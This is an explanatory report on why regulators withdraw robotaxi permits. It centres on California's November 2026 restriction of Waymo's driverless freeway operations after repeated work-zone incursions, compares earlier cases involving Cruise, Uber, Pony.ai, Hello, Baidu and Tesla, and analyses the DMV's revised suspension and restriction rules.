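Waymo updated the cars' software between 16 and 29 June. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, before every car had been updated, but did not offer passengers freeway rides again until late July. In the meantime, it presumably drove the cars on freeways without members of the public in them. Its report to NHTSA describes what Waymo changed but gives no results from this period, such as how many work zones the updated cars encountered and how they behaved there, so outsiders cannot tell from it how well the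 changes worked.

### Did the DMV restrict Waymo in the spring?

It is unclear whether the DMV ordered any part of the spring pause. In November the agency's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the 18 May incidents, but he did not say who had imposed the restrictions.

Accounts from June describe the freeway restriction as Waymo's own decision. The company told Reuters that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Its defect report attributes the decision to its Field Safety Committee, and NHTSA's letter also describes Waymo limiting its own operations. None of the three sources mentions a DMV order, and there is no known DMV decision to lift one.

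The pause was therefore probably voluntary, at least formally. The DMV may still have influenced it through an informal request, like the one that led Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023.

Whether the pause was purely voluntary affects who was responsible for the cars' return to freeways in July. If it was, Waymo alone decided its cars were ready, and the DMV had no formal occasion to review the fix. If the DMV had restricted the permit, it would have had to accept Waymo's corrections before the cars could return, and would share the blame for accepting a fix that failed.

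### The return in July

Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July and said Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The pause had lasted ten weeks in Phoenix and slightly longer elsewhere.

Waymo resumed freeway service gradually by city, but it did not hold back the more difficult stretches of road. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, the company said it was resuming freeway service across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". It could have reopened freeways but kept its cars away from planned roadworks until it had more evidence. That limit would have ruled out some trips and would not have covered emergency closures, but it would have avoided testing the new software on passengers and road workers.

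### Three cars on Route 101 and one on Interstate 280

On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. All three should have had the June software or a later version. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. In its statements to reporters, it did not explain why the fix had failed.

The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, for example while someone clears debris ahead. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, according to Potter, and the clip spread widely on social media.

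The two incidents suggest different weaknesses. On Route 101, the cars repeated the failure that the recall was supposed to fix. On Interstate 280, the car failed to respond properly to the police. Waymo had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles in June, but according to its description, the improvement applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped with a traffic break on an open road.

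Waymo had listed 13 incursions in roughly six months of freeway rides before the pause, and the DMV named three, all in November, in the 14 weeks after the return began. The June update may therefore have lowered the rate, but the counts may be incomplete, and nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many work zones the cars passed in each period. The DMV did not need to settle this question. Waymo had told the public in July that its cars could handle areas with construction, and they had now driven into an active closure. This cast doubt on the company's judgement of its own repairs as well as on the cars.

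### The order of 11 November

The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an imminent hazard "due to recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where there are workers, vehicles and equipment. The traffic break contributed to the decision, Groveman said, but the finding was about construction zones. Much of the argument depends on the incursions having recurred. In May the DMV could have regarded the problem as a defect Waymo was about to fix, but by November the cars had entered construction zones again with the fix installed.

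The order took effect on 11 November but did not become public until 17 November. Waymo stopped its freeway rides on the day of the order, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), so riders went almost a week without a public explanation from the state for the lost service.

The cars could still use city streets, where Waymo makes more than half a million trips a week. For most riders, the order meant a longer journey at worst. Waymo could also keep testing on California's freeways with a trained person at the wheel, because the DMV had changed only the deployment and driverless testing permits. Those tests could help Waymo return to driverless freeway driving, since it needs evidence from freeways to satisfy the DMV.

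Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must not only repair the fault on Route 101 but also show the DMV that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they may meet in their operational design domain. The agency will review Waymo's corrections and keep the restriction if it finds that deficiencies remain, MyNewsLA reported. The DMV gave no timetable. On 30 November Planetizen still described the cars as off the freeways, and by 5 December there was no news of a hearing, a further order or a return.

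### Waymo's reply

Waymo did not publicly contest the order and said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway operations. It said it had also stopped freeway rides outside California to evaluate its performance. That decision makes sense if the company believed the software was at fault, because a car in Phoenix would be as likely as one in Burlingame to misread a row of cones. It also spared Waymo from explaining why a car that California considered too dangerous for its freeways was safe enough for Arizona's. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports the order alongside Waymo's figures, which show far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

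Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. That may be partly right, because on three of the four days when cars entered work zones, more than one did: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. The problem may come from a few unusual layouts that the cars rarely encounter. Three cars entering one closure on Route 101, for example, could have resulted from the same software error.

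It also counts against Waymo that its cars entered work zones in clusters. When a human driver enters a work zone by mistake, the next driver may well notice the cones, but the next Waymo is likely to repeat the mistake, and the workers then face several cars instead of one. A fleet operator, unlike individual drivers, can also prevent this by warning the other cars as soon as one has gone wrong. After the spring incidents, Waymo had expanded remote assistance for cars that entered work zones, yet three cars got into the closure near Burlingame. Waymo may have had no time to react if they arrived together, but if they arrived several minutes apart, its monitoring failed as well as its driving software.

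### How the case differs from Cruise's

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A car hit a pedestrian and dragged her | No known injuries |
| Pattern | One dragging, after other crashes that summer | At least 16 incursions into work zones since April |
| Candour | Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging | The DMV's stated reasons concern only the driving |
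| Breadth of the order | All driverless driving in California | Driverless driving on California's freeways |
| Time from the incident to the order | 22 days | Six days |

The DMV acted faster against Waymo than against Cruise, even though nobody had been hurt in Waymo's case. By November, the agency already had records of similar incidents and a recall in which Waymo had described the defect. In Cruise's case, the agency did not know the most important fact about the crash for the first part of those 22 days.

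The orders differ in breadth partly because the rules had changed. In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly paper, and the California DMV rules of April 2026 let it restrict one. A restriction probably would not have solved the problem with Cruise, because its cars could misjudge a collision and drag someone on any street. Waymo's recall concerned freeways, so the DMV could bar its cars from freeways and still allow them on other roads.

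To issue a narrow order, a regulator also needs some trust in what the company reports about the fault in its cars. Waymo had told NHTSA which cars were affected, on which roads and why. Cruise had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian, so the DMV had little reason to rely on its account of where its cars were still safe.

The Waymo order is also weak on the traffic break, in which a car tried to pass a line of patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Police direct traffic on city streets too, and the DMV has not publicly explained why the car would behave better there.

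## Which other robotaxi incidents led to a withdrawal, and which did not?

Besides the Cruise and Waymo orders, at least six withdrawals followed problems with self-driving cars between 2016 and 2026, and four of the six involved no reported injuries. Regulators left permits in place after Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut and after a Waymo car hit a child. The severity of an injury is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will lose its permission to operate. The earliest cases involved test cars with a person at the wheel, which are not strictly robotaxis, but the same agencies used the same powers.

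### Uber's unpermitted cars in San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, each with a safety driver, without a testing permit from the California DMV. Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars could not yet drive without a person watching them. It compared them to cars with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*).

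The DMV spent a week demanding that Uber stop, according to DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016). Uber had no permit that the DMV could suspend, so on 21 December the agency revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, saying they were not marked as test vehicles. Uber then took the cars off the road.

The reason for this withdrawal was unrelated to how well the cars drove. KQED reported that the DMV said it could issue a testing permit in less than 72 hours, and that its director, Jean Shiomoto, promised in a letter to speed up Uber's application. Uber instead sent the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them. Uber later returned to California and was testing in San Francisco again by March 2018.

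### The fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber immediately stopped testing in all four cities where it operated self-driving cars. Eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing in the state (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Because Uber had already stopped, the order took no cars off the road, but it meant Uber could no longer decide for itself when to resume testing there.

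In a letter to Uber's chief executive, Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies put public safety first. He had promoted Arizona as a place with few rules for self-driving cars, and earlier that month he had allowed companies to run them with nobody at the wheel.

Ducey acted long before anyone had established the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot suspend permits, finished its investigation in late 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes how both the car and the person supervising it failed.

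The automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was designed to handle. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and relied on the operator to do that. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

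The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures to counter the complacency that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

Another contributing factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to apply before testing and have experts evaluate each application. Applications would include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. Arizona stopped Uber after a death, but it had not examined the company's precautions beforehand.

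In May 2018, Ducey's spokesman said the suspension was still in place, according to KQED. Uber ended its Arizona testing that month, as METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018) reported.

### Pony.ai's two permits

California's first suspension of a driverless testing permit followed a crash that hurt nobody. On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont while driving itself. The DMV suspended the company's permit on 19 November, 22 days later, and the public learned of it in mid-December. Pony.ai had held the permit for about six months and had ten cars registered under it, according to Jin and Goh (2021), in *California Halts Pony.Ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident*.

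Jin and Goh wrote that crashes in driverless testing were not uncommon and that it was unclear why Pony.ai's crash led to a suspension. One likely reason is that no other vehicle was involved. A company can blame many crashes on another driver, as Cruise's chief executive did in 2023, but when a car hits a fixed object on its own, the car is probably at fault. NHTSA later told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect, and in March 2022 the company agreed to recall three cars, which it had already repaired.

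The suspension did not affect Pony.ai's permit for testing with safety drivers, but the DMV revoked that permit in May 2022. While reviewing the company's renewal application, the agency had found numerous violations on the drivers' records (UPI, 2022). Its concerns were about three of Pony.ai's 71 safety drivers (Wessling, 2022, *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit*). The revocation left the company without any permit to test in California.

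Even three drivers out of 71 matter, because the crash in Tempe had shown how much can depend on a single safety driver. The expiry date was also useful, because it led to a routine renewal in which the DMV found the violations without having to wait for a crash.

### A trapped pedestrian in Zhuzhou

The Chinese bike-sharing company Hello, formerly Hellobike, began robotaxi trials in Zhuzhou in August 2025, with 20 to 30 cars on the road each day. On 6 December, one of them hit two pedestrians and trapped one underneath. Bystanders and police lifted the car, and both victims went to hospital. Industry insiders thought it was probably the first serious injury in China's autonomous vehicle market, according to Zhang in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*.

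Hello's robotaxi service stopped within five days, but sources disagree about who stopped it. Hello's customer service said the company itself had suspended the service, according to Jiemian News' *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026) attributes the suspension to the authorities. According to 赵 (2026), in *哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资，投后估值近30亿美元*, the city halted all driverless vehicles, which would include those of companies that had done nothing wrong. No known published order settles the matter.

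FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that a Hello car in Zhuzhou had already been in a collision in November and had not stopped immediately afterwards. The service apparently continued despite this warning.

In June 2026 the Zhuzhou service was still suspended, and police had commissioned technical tests of the car. But Hello, like Uber when it moved to Arizona, was free to carry on elsewhere. By September it had built more than 100 cars of a new model, the first of them for Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and had raised about $100 million from investors.

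### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, which is run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stalled in the road in Wuhan. Local police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

The stoppage was nonetheless dangerous. Some cars stopped on the city's ring roads, and other vehicles ran into the back of several of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the car's emergency button and phone brought no effective help. The same article says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as designed. Baidu had still not publicly explained the cause in September.

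Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that all its robotaxis in Wuhan had stopped taking orders. Three national agencies, including the industry ministry, then met officials from cities with robotaxis, told them to review safety, and halted new licences across the country, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The report, published on 29 April, relied on unnamed people familiar with the decision.

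The freeze stopped every company from adding robotaxis, starting a test project or entering a new city, but it let existing fleets continue. Pony.ai and another Chinese company, WeRide, said their services were running normally. California has no close equivalent, because its DMV acts on one company's permits at a time. A national freeze makes sense if regulators suspect that rivals' cars would also stop if they lost their network connection. But it also punishes companies whose cars have never failed in this way, and it leaves their existing cars on the road even though those cars may have the same weakness.

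Chinese regulators had already frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, but for a reason unrelated to road safety. They wanted to calm Wuhan residents who feared that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

The 2026 freeze lasted about three months. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents filmed Baidu's cars back on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. In August passengers could hail them again in some outlying districts, though a user in Caidian, one of those districts, waited a long time without getting a car.

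China also drafted a mandatory national standard to address the suspected weakness across the industry. The final draft, ready on 16 June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance using its own systems.

### San Francisco's power cut

A similar stoppage happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, three months before the one in Wuhan. A large power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm. It said a surge in these requests had caused delays. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

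Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls this outage similar to Wuhan's, "albeit less dramatic". In both cities, robotaxis that relied on remote help stopped in the road when many of them ran into trouble at once. Yet California took no known action against Waymo's permits, and the CPUC approved the company's expansion the following August.

The outcomes may have differed for several reasons. The trouble in San Francisco began with a power cut outside Waymo's control, and Waymo explained within days what had gone wrong. Baidu gave no such explanation to the public or its passengers, and its cars had stopped among faster traffic. The two governments also have different habits, and two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

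### Other incidents without a suspension

**Stopped school buses.** In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. It had counted about 20 violations by early December, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles and changed the software again, but the district reported further violations in January 2026. No child was hurt in any of the incidents, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

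Waymo's later trouble on California's freeways followed much the same course. Unlike California, though, Texas required no state permit for driverless taxis at the time of the school-bus violations, and a school district could only ask Waymo to stop. A law passed in 2025 introduced a permit, but companies did not need one until 2026.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation, but the DMV left Waymo's permits in place.

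The Waymo car hit a pedestrian, as the Cruise car had, but it stayed where it was afterwards, and Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day. If Waymo's account is right, the crash was also weak evidence of a fault. A stricter regulator might still have asked why the car was driving at 17 miles an hour past parked cars outside a school.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they could drive onto flooded roads. The DMV could have suspended the cars while the recall was open, but it is not known to have done so. A recall alone evidently does not lead to a suspension, even when the defect could seriously endanger passengers.

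**Tesla in Austin.** Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Zhang noted that its cars had minor collisions with parked vehicles. By early 2026 Tesla had reported more than a dozen crashes to NHTSA, but it asked the agency to withhold its descriptions of them from the public, so outsiders could not easily judge who was at fault. Texas is not known to have suspended the service, and for most of that time the state had no robotaxi permit that it could suspend.

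A Waymo car drove past police cars at an active crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026, and another blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting the next month, according to Fortune (2026). Neither incident is known to have led to a withdrawal, but a similar failure at a police traffic break contributed to California's freeway order that November.

### The cases compared

The table shows the number of days from the incident to the first known withdrawal. A dash means that there was no known withdrawal, or that the withdrawal did not follow a single incident.

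| Date | Company and place | Harm | Stated ground | Days to action | Breadth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | Uber, San Francisco | None cited | Cars not marked as test vehicles | 7, from launch | 16 cars | Uber moved the cars to Arizona and later returned |
| Mar 2018 | Uber, Tempe | One death | Failure to put public safety first | 8 | All Uber's testing in Arizona | Uber closed its Arizona testing |
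| Oct 2021 | Pony.ai, Fremont | No injuries | Solo collision | 22 | Driverless testing in California | Recall of three cars |
| May 2022 | Pony.ai, California | None | Safety drivers' records | — | Testing with safety drivers | No California permits left |
| Oct 2023 | Cruise, San Francisco | Pedestrian hit and dragged | Unsafe driving; withheld information | 22 | All driverless driving in California | Robotaxi business closed |
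| Dec 2025 | Hello, Zhuzhou | Two people in hospital | None published | 5 at most | The city's Hello service, perhaps all driverless vehicles | Still suspended in June 2026 |
| Mar 2026 | Baidu, Wuhan | Collisions, no reported injuries | System failure | 1 | Baidu's Wuhan service, then new licences nationwide | Partial return from July |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo, California freeways | No known injuries | Imminent hazard from repeated work-zone incursions | 6 | Driverless freeway driving | In force in early December |
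| 2025–26 | Waymo, Austin school buses | No injuries | — | — | — | Recall; NTSB investigation |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo, San Francisco power cut | Blocked streets | — | — | — | Waymo paused overnight |
| Jan 2026 | Waymo, Santa Monica | Child with minor injuries | — | — | — | NHTSA investigation |
| May 2026 | Waymo, flooded roads | Risk of entering floodwater | — | — | — | Recall |
| From June 2025 | Tesla, Austin | Mostly minor crashes | — | — | — | Service continued |

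Five of the eight withdrawals followed no reported injury. All three cases with a death or serious injury led to a withdrawal, so severity matters to some extent. A regulator seems likely to act when a self-driving car badly hurts someone and the car or its operator is plausibly at fault. But injuries alone don't explain why the freeway incursions and the school-bus violations had different outcomes, or why the Wuhan and San Francisco cases did.

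The company's conduct explains some of the remaining cases. Uber's lack of a permit and Pony.ai's poor checks on its drivers were enough for a withdrawal without any crash, and Cruise's withholding of information was one of the DMV's grounds. In other cases the incident pointed to a fault that other cars might share, as when Pony.ai's car hit a divider on its own or Waymo's cars entered work zones after the repair. The outcome also depends on whether any authority has granted a permission that it can withdraw. The lack of one largely explains why the Austin incidents ended in recalls and investigations.

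These cases don't establish a reliable rule. The California DMV made five of the eight withdrawals, so the pattern may mostly reflect one agency, whose rules changed along the way. The incidents without a suspension are all from 2025 and 2026, and all but Tesla's involve Waymo. Regulators may have become more tolerant as robotaxis grew familiar, or they may trust Waymo more than they trusted Cruise or Uber, but the table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

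These cases are also a skewed sample, because suspensions make the news but most minor crashes do not, and an agency's private request to run fewer cars may never become public. Without a full count of comparable incidents, nobody can calculate how often a given kind of failure leads to a company losing its permit. An agency's stated grounds are uncertain evidence too, because it will naturally cite the reason that is easiest to defend, which may not be the one that persuaded it to act.

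## What rules let a regulator withdraw a permit, and what must a company show to get it back?

The California DMV can withdraw a robotaxi permit if the cars are dangerous, if the company has broken a rule or supplied false information, or if another agency has acted against the company. In 2023 the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit. Since 28 April 2026 it has also been able to restrict one. To get its permit back, a company must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem, but the rules set no test for this and no deadline for the DMV's decision.

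### The rules in 2023

When the DMV acted against Cruise, separate rules governed deployment permits and testing permits. Section 228.20 of the California Code of Regulations, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, let the DMV suspend or revoke a deployment permit after 30 days' written notice if the company had lost its insurance or other financial cover, given misleading information in its application, failed to report a change to that information within ten days, or broken another deployment rule.

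The DMV could suspend a deployment permit at once on six grounds:

- The DMV had suspended or revoked the company's licence as a vehicle manufacturer, distributor or remanufacturer.
- The company had deployed self-driving functions that it had not disclosed in its application.
- The company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- NHTSA had determined that the technology disabled safety equipment that federal law requires.
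- The cars were under an open federal recall concerning the technology.
- The cars' performance led the DMV to determine that they were not safe for the public.

It could not revoke a deployment permit without notice.

Section 227.42 of the California Code of Regulations, *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, required only 15 days' notice, and none when safety called for immediate action. In that case the DMV had to stop the testing. It was allowed, but not required, to stop dangerous deployment, even though deployed cars carry paying passengers.

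Neither rule let the DMV order a company to run fewer cars or stay off certain roads. The closest option was a suspension over a recall, which applied only to the recalled vehicles. So when the DMV wanted Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, it could only request the cut. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to either suspend the whole permit or let every car keep driving.

### Why the DMV wanted a power to restrict

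The California DMV published its proposed rules in April 2025, took comments until June, and revised the text twice before adopting it. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* says the agency's existing powers allowed "only a complete cessation of operation on public roads". The agency wanted a measure that would make companies fix their faults without stopping all their operations.

In California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment permits, section 228.22 lets the DMV restrict a permit when the problem does not require a full suspension or revocation. For example, the DMV can cut the fleet in one district but not elsewhere. The list of restrictions is open-ended, so the DMV could presumably lower the top speed too.

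The DMV wanted to match the restriction to the fault. If a company's cars misjudged distances in heavy rain, for example, the DMV could keep them parked when it rained. If nobody yet knew when the fault occurred, it could require a safety driver in every car. The company would then keep collecting evidence on public roads, with someone ready to take over.

A restriction is also easier for a regulator to justify than a suspension, because it disrupts passengers and the company less. This should lead the DMV to act earlier and more often. But the DMV might choose a restriction when it should stop the whole fleet, particularly if only the company can say how far the fault extends.

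### With notice or without

The new section 228.24 still separates ordinary from urgent action. Part (a) lists the grounds that require the DMV to give 30 days' notice, and part (b) lists those that allow it to act at once. The table sorts these grounds into four kinds of trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Grounds for immediate action | Grounds for action after 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| How the vehicles perform | Deployment poses an imminent hazard | The DMV has good cause to find an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury |
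| What the company does | It deploys functions that it did not disclose in its application | It lacks financial cover, breaks the autonomous vehicle law or the deployment rules, fails to report changes, or does not answer the DMV's requests for information |
| Whether its information is true | It misrepresents information about the safety of its automated driving system | It submits incorrect or misleading information to the DMV |
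| What has been decided elsewhere | An open recall, a NHTSA finding about disabled safety equipment, certain federal orders, or the loss of another vehicle licence | Certain federal orders, or the loss of a permit to carry goods |

The DMV can now immediately revoke or restrict a deployment permit, as well as suspend it. The rule on misleading information, which used to cover only the application, now covers anything the company submits, including data reports and answers to questions. Silence like Cruise's in 2023 might still not meet either of the grounds that concern information, because one requires a misrepresentation and the other requires a submission.

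The DMV also changed what it must find before acting immediately, from cars being "not safe for the public's operation" to an imminent hazard. The new standard looks harder to meet, because a car that often blocks junctions might be unsafe for the public without being likely to injure anyone severely. The definition of imminent hazard does cover worsening an existing severe injury, which fits the Cruise crash.

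On some grounds, the DMV may either act at once or give 30 days' notice. It has this choice, for example, if the Federal Transit Administration, which oversees public transport, restricts a company's vehicles. The rules include no criteria for choosing between the two.

The rules are carelessly drafted in places. Section 228.22 lets the DMV restrict a deployment permit immediately if the company's "testing" poses an imminent hazard, apparently because someone copied the wording from the testing rules. A company that argued this power does not cover its commercial service would probably lose, because section 228.24(b) gives the DMV the same power and correctly refers to deployment.

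### What each trigger requires the DMV to prove

**Performance.** To act against a permit because of how the cars drive, the DMV has to predict how they will drive in the future. A past crash matters mainly as evidence for that prediction, which the DMV often has to make before anyone knows what caused the crash. This trigger is the most closely connected to danger, but it is the easiest for a company to dispute, because the company can argue that the crash was a freak event or another driver's fault.

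The DMV can usually prove from documents that a company has lost its insurance or ignored a request for information. These failures may show little about how the cars drive. An uninsured robotaxi is no more likely to crash than an insured one, although anyone it injures is less likely to be compensated. Ignoring a request is more serious because the DMV can't judge the cars' safety without the answer.

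The ground covering undisclosed functions is partly about conduct and partly about information. If a company got a permit for city streets and then enabled a freeway function it had never mentioned, the DMV could stop it without showing that the function was dangerous. This is reasonable because the DMV approved only the functions the company had described.

A false statement gives the DMV reason to doubt everything else the company has told it, including any claim that a fault is limited to certain cars or roads. But the DMV must first discover that the statement is false, and it must decide whether the company misrepresented safety information or merely submitted something incorrect. Of the two, only misrepresentation permits immediate action. The rules do not specify whether a misrepresentation has to be deliberate.

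The DMV can rely on another agency's decision without repeating its investigation. NHTSA, for example, has engineers and legal powers that a state licensing agency lacks. The DMV can also rely on some of its own decisions, such as the suspension of a permit to carry goods, which matters mainly for self-driving lorries.

Recalls are an awkward ground for suspension because companies usually start them. A company that promptly reports a defect to NHTSA also gives the DMV grounds to suspend the affected cars that day. If the DMV routinely used this power, companies would have a reason to delay their reports or argue that a fault was not a safety defect. The DMV's apparent restraint over Waymo's recalls may make companies more willing to report defects.

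The word "open" also causes difficulty because a company can update its whole fleet over the air before it files the recall report. The DMV might then have no open recall to act on, even if nobody has yet shown that the update works. Pony.ai similarly repaired its three cars before it agreed to recall them.

### Hearings

Under Section 228.26, a company that has received 30 days' notice has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it does, the DMV must hold the hearing before the order takes effect. If the DMV has not decided by the order's effective date, it must postpone the order until it has.

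After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. If Waymo received its November order on the day it took effect, its deadline to request a hearing passed before the public learned of the order.

The DMV's director or an officer or employee the director appoints conducts the hearing, so the company is asking the DMV to reverse its own decision. The hearing covers only the grounds listed in section 228.24. A company can therefore, it seems, argue that its cars are not an imminent hazard, but not that a milder restriction would have been enough. The second argument might be the better one for a company facing a full suspension.

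The deployment rules also set a 30-day limit for announcing the result of a hearing on a refused application. If the same limit applies to a suspension, a company could wait about eight weeks from the order to the decision. Many companies would do better to spend that time fixing the problem.

These procedures put public safety ahead of the company's income while the facts are uncertain. That is defensible because an injury may be permanent, while a company can recover from a few weeks of lost fares. But a small company with one service in one city might not survive a long suspension, even if it eventually won its case.

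### What companies, unions and local bodies wanted

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies commenting on the draft complained that they had no clear way to resume operating after submitting evidence of a repair. The DMV responded by adding that it "shall lift" an order once it is satisfied. It also dropped a provision under which a company could have lost its testing permit because an affiliate failed to answer a request for information.

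Unions and lawyers wanted stricter triggers. The Teamsters, a union whose members include many lorry drivers, asked the DMV to extend "imminent hazard" to minor injuries and likely crashes. They also proposed a compulsory halt, or stand-down, and then an analysis of the cause after any crash that injured or killed someone. Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers for injured people, also called for stand-downs after injury crashes.

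The DMV kept its definition and did not require a stand-down. It replied that it could already suspend or restrict a permit after a serious crash, immediately or after an investigation, depending on the circumstances.

A halt after every injury would often punish a company for crashes that human drivers caused, such as rear-end collisions that injure robotaxi passengers. Because robotaxis spend all day in traffic, a large enough fleet might hardly ever be allowed to drive. There is a stronger case for a halt after a death or serious injury in which the robotaxi may have been at fault, because the DMV would then not need to find an imminent hazard before it had the evidence.

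The Teamsters also wanted the DMV to require independent audits and compliance with UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The DMV refused both requests, arguing that companies could show in different ways that their cars were safe and that it could ask for more information when needed.

The town of Yountville, in the Napa Valley, and several transit agencies asked the DMV to allow small autonomous buses for short trips to and from main transit routes. The DMV agreed to allow buses carrying up to 15 people. As a result, it also made the Federal Transit Administration's orders a new ground for withdrawing a permit.

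### Thresholds without numbers

The California DMV's two main safety thresholds are an "unreasonable risk" and an "imminent hazard". The rules do not define an unreasonable risk, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. The definition of an imminent hazard in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing permits requires a "substantial likelihood" that severe injury will occur before an investigation is complete, but does not specify what likelihood counts as substantial.

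The DMV borrowed both terms from federal practice. It wrote that "unreasonable risk" follows the standard NHTSA uses to investigate defects, and that "imminent hazard" follows US Department of Transportation thresholds. Federal hazardous materials law defines an imminent hazard in very similar words, also without specifying a number. The DMV and companies can therefore look to federal decisions for guidance, but those decisions concern defective parts and dangerous cargo more often than driving software.

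The DMV applies the "unreasonable risk" standard to granting permits as well as withdrawing them. Before the revision, a company applying for a deployment permit had to satisfy the DMV that its vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is more realistic, since no car is entirely safe, but it does not specify how much risk is reasonable or whether human drivers are the right comparison.

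The DMV has also not explained what likelihood of injury is "substantial" under the definition of an imminent hazard, or whether it should count the risk across the whole fleet. Suppose a fault gives each car a one-in-a-million chance per day of severely injuring someone, and the investigation will take 30 days. A fleet of 100 cars would have about a 0.3% chance of causing such an injury in that time, and a fleet of 3,000 cars about a 9% chance. If the DMV counts the whole fleet, the same fault could justify an immediate order against a large company but not against a small one. That would make sense for protecting the public, though the large company might call it unfair.

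The DMV has good reasons not to set a number of injuries or incidents that would trigger a suspension. Serious failures are rare and differ from one another, so a limit based on injuries would make the DMV wait until enough people had been hurt. A limit based on lesser incidents would lead to disputes over which incidents count. A company might also try to stay just below the limit instead of fixing its cars.

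Discretion also has drawbacks. A company cannot tell from the rules whether the DMV will act after the second incident or the tenth, so it cannot easily decide when to pause its own service. The DMV may treat two companies with similar records differently, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reason was safety, politics or a bad relationship with the agency.

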